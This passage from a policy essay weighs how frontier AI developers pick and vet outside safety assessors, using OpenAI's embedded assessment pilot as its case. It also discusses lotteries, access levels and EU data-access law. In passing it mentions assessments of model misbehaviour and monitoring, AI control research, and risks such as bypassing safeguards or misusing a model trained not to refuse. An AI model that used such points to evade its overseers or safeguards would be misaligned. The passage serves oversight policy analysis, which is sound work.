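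| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

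Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. The full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

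Apollo's terms are similar. As Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as essential. The right is valuable because it lets readers tell a clean result from one that OpenAI's restrictions made impossible to check.

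Goodfire's role looks less independent. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work for OpenAI, and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The possibility of an acquisition makes Goodfire an awkward choice of examiner, though it reportedly turned OpenAI down.

#### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo has a list of pre-approved employees, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the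 company's internal Slack messages, where employees might mention problems that no formal document records.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows how such work goes, but he is also in a dispute with the company.

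OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that OpenAI expects "to deepen these relationships over time". The company also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The critics are right about the promise, because Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's reply is a better defence of the pilot as a first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment for early 2027, which will test that defence.

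Apollo has since complained in public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. The hope of renewal hasn't kept Apollo quiet, since it spoke up less than three weeks after the pilot's announcement, but whether OpenAI invites it back will be more informative.

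### Whether a draw would have helped

Nearly all of these complaints are about what the assessors may see and publish, which a lottery would not have changed. The choice of teams was less controversial. Mowshowitz, who also thinks OpenAI broke its promise, calls them four good picks.

A draw could still protect against a developer that avoids its critics. Suppose eight teams qualify for four places, with two teams in each of four specialties, and three of the eight are known critics. A developer that chooses freely can leave out all three. A simple draw would include at least one critic 93 per cent of the time, but would cover all four specialties only 23 per cent of the time. Drawing one team from each specialty would always cover all four, and would still include a critic at least 87.5 per cent of the time.

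Drawing lots within a specialty works only if more than one team has the skill and staff to do the work. Apollo's pilot takes six people for four months, which few safety organisations can spare. New teams would also need more help from the developer's employees than METR or Apollo did, which had both worked with OpenAI before.

The developer should also fix the terms of access before it draws the winners. Otherwise it could offer broad access to a friendly winner and narrow access to a critic.

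Random selection may be more useful for choosing what the assessors inspect. Suppose a developer has 20 training runs, two of which went badly. If it picks five to show an assessor, it can leave out both. A random draw of five would include at least one bad run 45 per cent of the time, and a draw of ten would do so 76 per cent of the time. OpenAI's choice of run for METR is easier to defend than most, because its largest run is an obvious one to examine. Random selection would also work for checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and for records of what a model did, and it needs no additional teams.

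### Vetting before the draw

A draw among all applicants would be reckless for a dangerous model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could get help with a cyberattack from a version trained not to refuse requests. If 200 people apply for 20 places and two of them plan to misuse the model, a draw without vetting has a 19 per cent chance of admitting at least one of the two. Vetting that catches nine in ten such people would reduce the risk to about 2 per cent.

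Security alone requires only that vetting come before access, and checking 20 winners would take much less work than checking 200 applicants. But the developer's staff would then know who had won when they judged them, and they could fail a critic on vague grounds and draw another name. Vetting everyone before the draw makes this harder, because nobody knows which applicants will win. The extra work is modest for the deepest access, where there are few credible applicants.

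Vetting should become stricter as access becomes deeper. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for evaluators:

- **AL1** combines prompts and outputs with minimal information about the model. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **AL2** adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in ability.
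- **AL3** gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information. It might suit a step change in ability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the results.

A developer might verify only identity for AL1, inspect a team's security practices for AL2 and screen each person for AL3. The most dangerous models require the deepest access and the strictest vetting, so they have the smallest pool of eligible teams, even though an independent choice of team matters most for them.

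*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, gives a more detailed list of risks. Its seven categories are theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that persists. The report rates each category against six types of access, from ordinary prompts to the developer's computing infrastructure.

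An honest team can still leak files by accident, lose a password to a hacker or keep an account that should have expired. Background checks don't address these risks, so vetting also has to cover how a team handles data and closes accounts. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, based their severity ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff from frontier developers. The ratings are therefore informed judgements, not estimates of how often each problem occurs.

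In cybersecurity, developers can vet applicants without a lottery. According to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, outside organisations can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Such a programme can admit everyone who passes its checks, because the developer is mainly changing what an account may do. Deciding who passes is hard, because a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find a flaw in the same software, so their prompts reveal little about their intentions. Checks on identity, employer and past work are easier, but they favour people with recognised jobs.

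### When vetting becomes gatekeeping

One commenter on the same essay said that cybersecurity safeguards had been a "huge issue" for research on AI control, which develops ways to contain models that may not be trustworthy. Control researchers may need a model's hacking capabilities without being security professionals, so a programme that admits only professional defenders would exclude them. Another commenter knew of no similar programme for relaxing the limits on AI research itself. Both comments date from mid-2026, and developers adjust these safeguards often.

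Developers can also apply legitimate grounds for rejection too broadly. OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could inadvertently carry technical know-how between them. A developer could reject a team for that reason, even though experience with rival models helps make an evaluator good. A small university group might fail a security screening because it can't afford secure equipment. OpenAI avoids that problem with Transluce by supplying the devices and workspace.

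A fair draw would preserve any bias in the vetting, just as grant lotteries preserve bias in the screening before them. Suppose 40 teams apply and ten of them are critics. If the vetters reject half of the critics but only a tenth of the others, critics make up 16 per cent of the draw instead of 25 per cent.

### Who should decide

An independent body could do the vetting instead. The closest precedent is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. It lets researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. A regulator in the country where the platform is established decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The platform can object that a request would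 endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

Harrington and Vermeulen note that this law may cover AI products on large platforms. Two nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have used it to ask Microsoft for data on public use of its AI assistant, Copilot. But the article concerns platform data, which many teams can study at once, so the regulator never has to choose between two qualified applicants for the last place. A body allocating embedded assessments would have to make that choice. It would also need technical staff who could judge a developer's security objections, and they would have to see some of the secrets they were helping to protect.

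*Published criteria with a right of appeal* would be quicker to set up, because a developer could adopt them on its own. They would help most with rejections that are mistaken or stretch the criteria, but only if someone other than the original vetters hears the appeal and can see the evidence. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that few developers had adequate appeals even for researchers whose accounts they had suspended. OpenAI's pilot does better for the teams it selected, since Transluce can take a dispute that its contact at the company doesn't resolve to the Safety and Security Committee. But that committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, and teams OpenAI didn't select have no agreement under which to complain.

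A *draw among vetted teams* needs no new institution either, and it stops the developer from influencing the final choice. It doesn't help a team that failed vetting, or one that wins a place but gets too little access to be useful.

For embedded assessments, an independent body is probably the most valuable of these remedies, because developers have most of their influence when they set the terms and vet the teams, before a lottery could begin. A lottery is worth adding once several teams qualify for the same work. In the meantime, developers could at least publish how many teams they considered and why they rejected the others.

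### The same models for outsiders

Developers could also turn fewer people away. *Model access for third-parties* proposes that outside safety researchers get the same models as developers' own employees. It defines outsiders broadly, including evaluators, academics and grantmakers, but leaves out the general public, trailing AI companies and, for the most part, governments.

The essay is mainly about using models to speed up research. It predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and argues that this delay will put outsiders at a greater disadvantage as progress accelerates. In one projection for February 2029, the best internal models make software research 84 times faster, while models three months older make it 9 times faster. These numbers depend on a speculative forecast, and the essay says they probably overstate the gap, because outsiders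 will often work on tasks where AI helps less. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that a few months' delay can matter a lot when models improve quickly.

Under this proposal, outsiders would pay for their own computing at cost, mostly with philanthropic money, so developers would have less reason to ration it. Security would still limit how many outsiders could have access. One commenter argues that the added risk would be manageable if there were, say, one outsider for every five employees with access. Expected leaks would then rise by 20 per cent if outsiders were as likely to leak as employees, and by 60 per cent if they were three times as likely, so the proposal still depends on vetting. Another commenter thinks that access to unreleased models might now require government approval, which a developer couldn't waive.

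Someone would also have to decide who counts as a safety researcher. The essay leaves open whether giving access to three to five organisations would achieve most of the benefit or whether everyone on its long list should get access. If only a few organisations got access, the developer would again be choosing them by invitation.

Equal access would help people who study the models less than people who use them. As one commenter points out, studying a model often requires fine-tuning it or having access to its internals, which an ordinary account doesn't provide. An embedded assessor also needs documents, a secure workplace and hours of employees' time. So even if developers stopped rationing accounts for safety researchers, they could still have only a few embedded places to offer.
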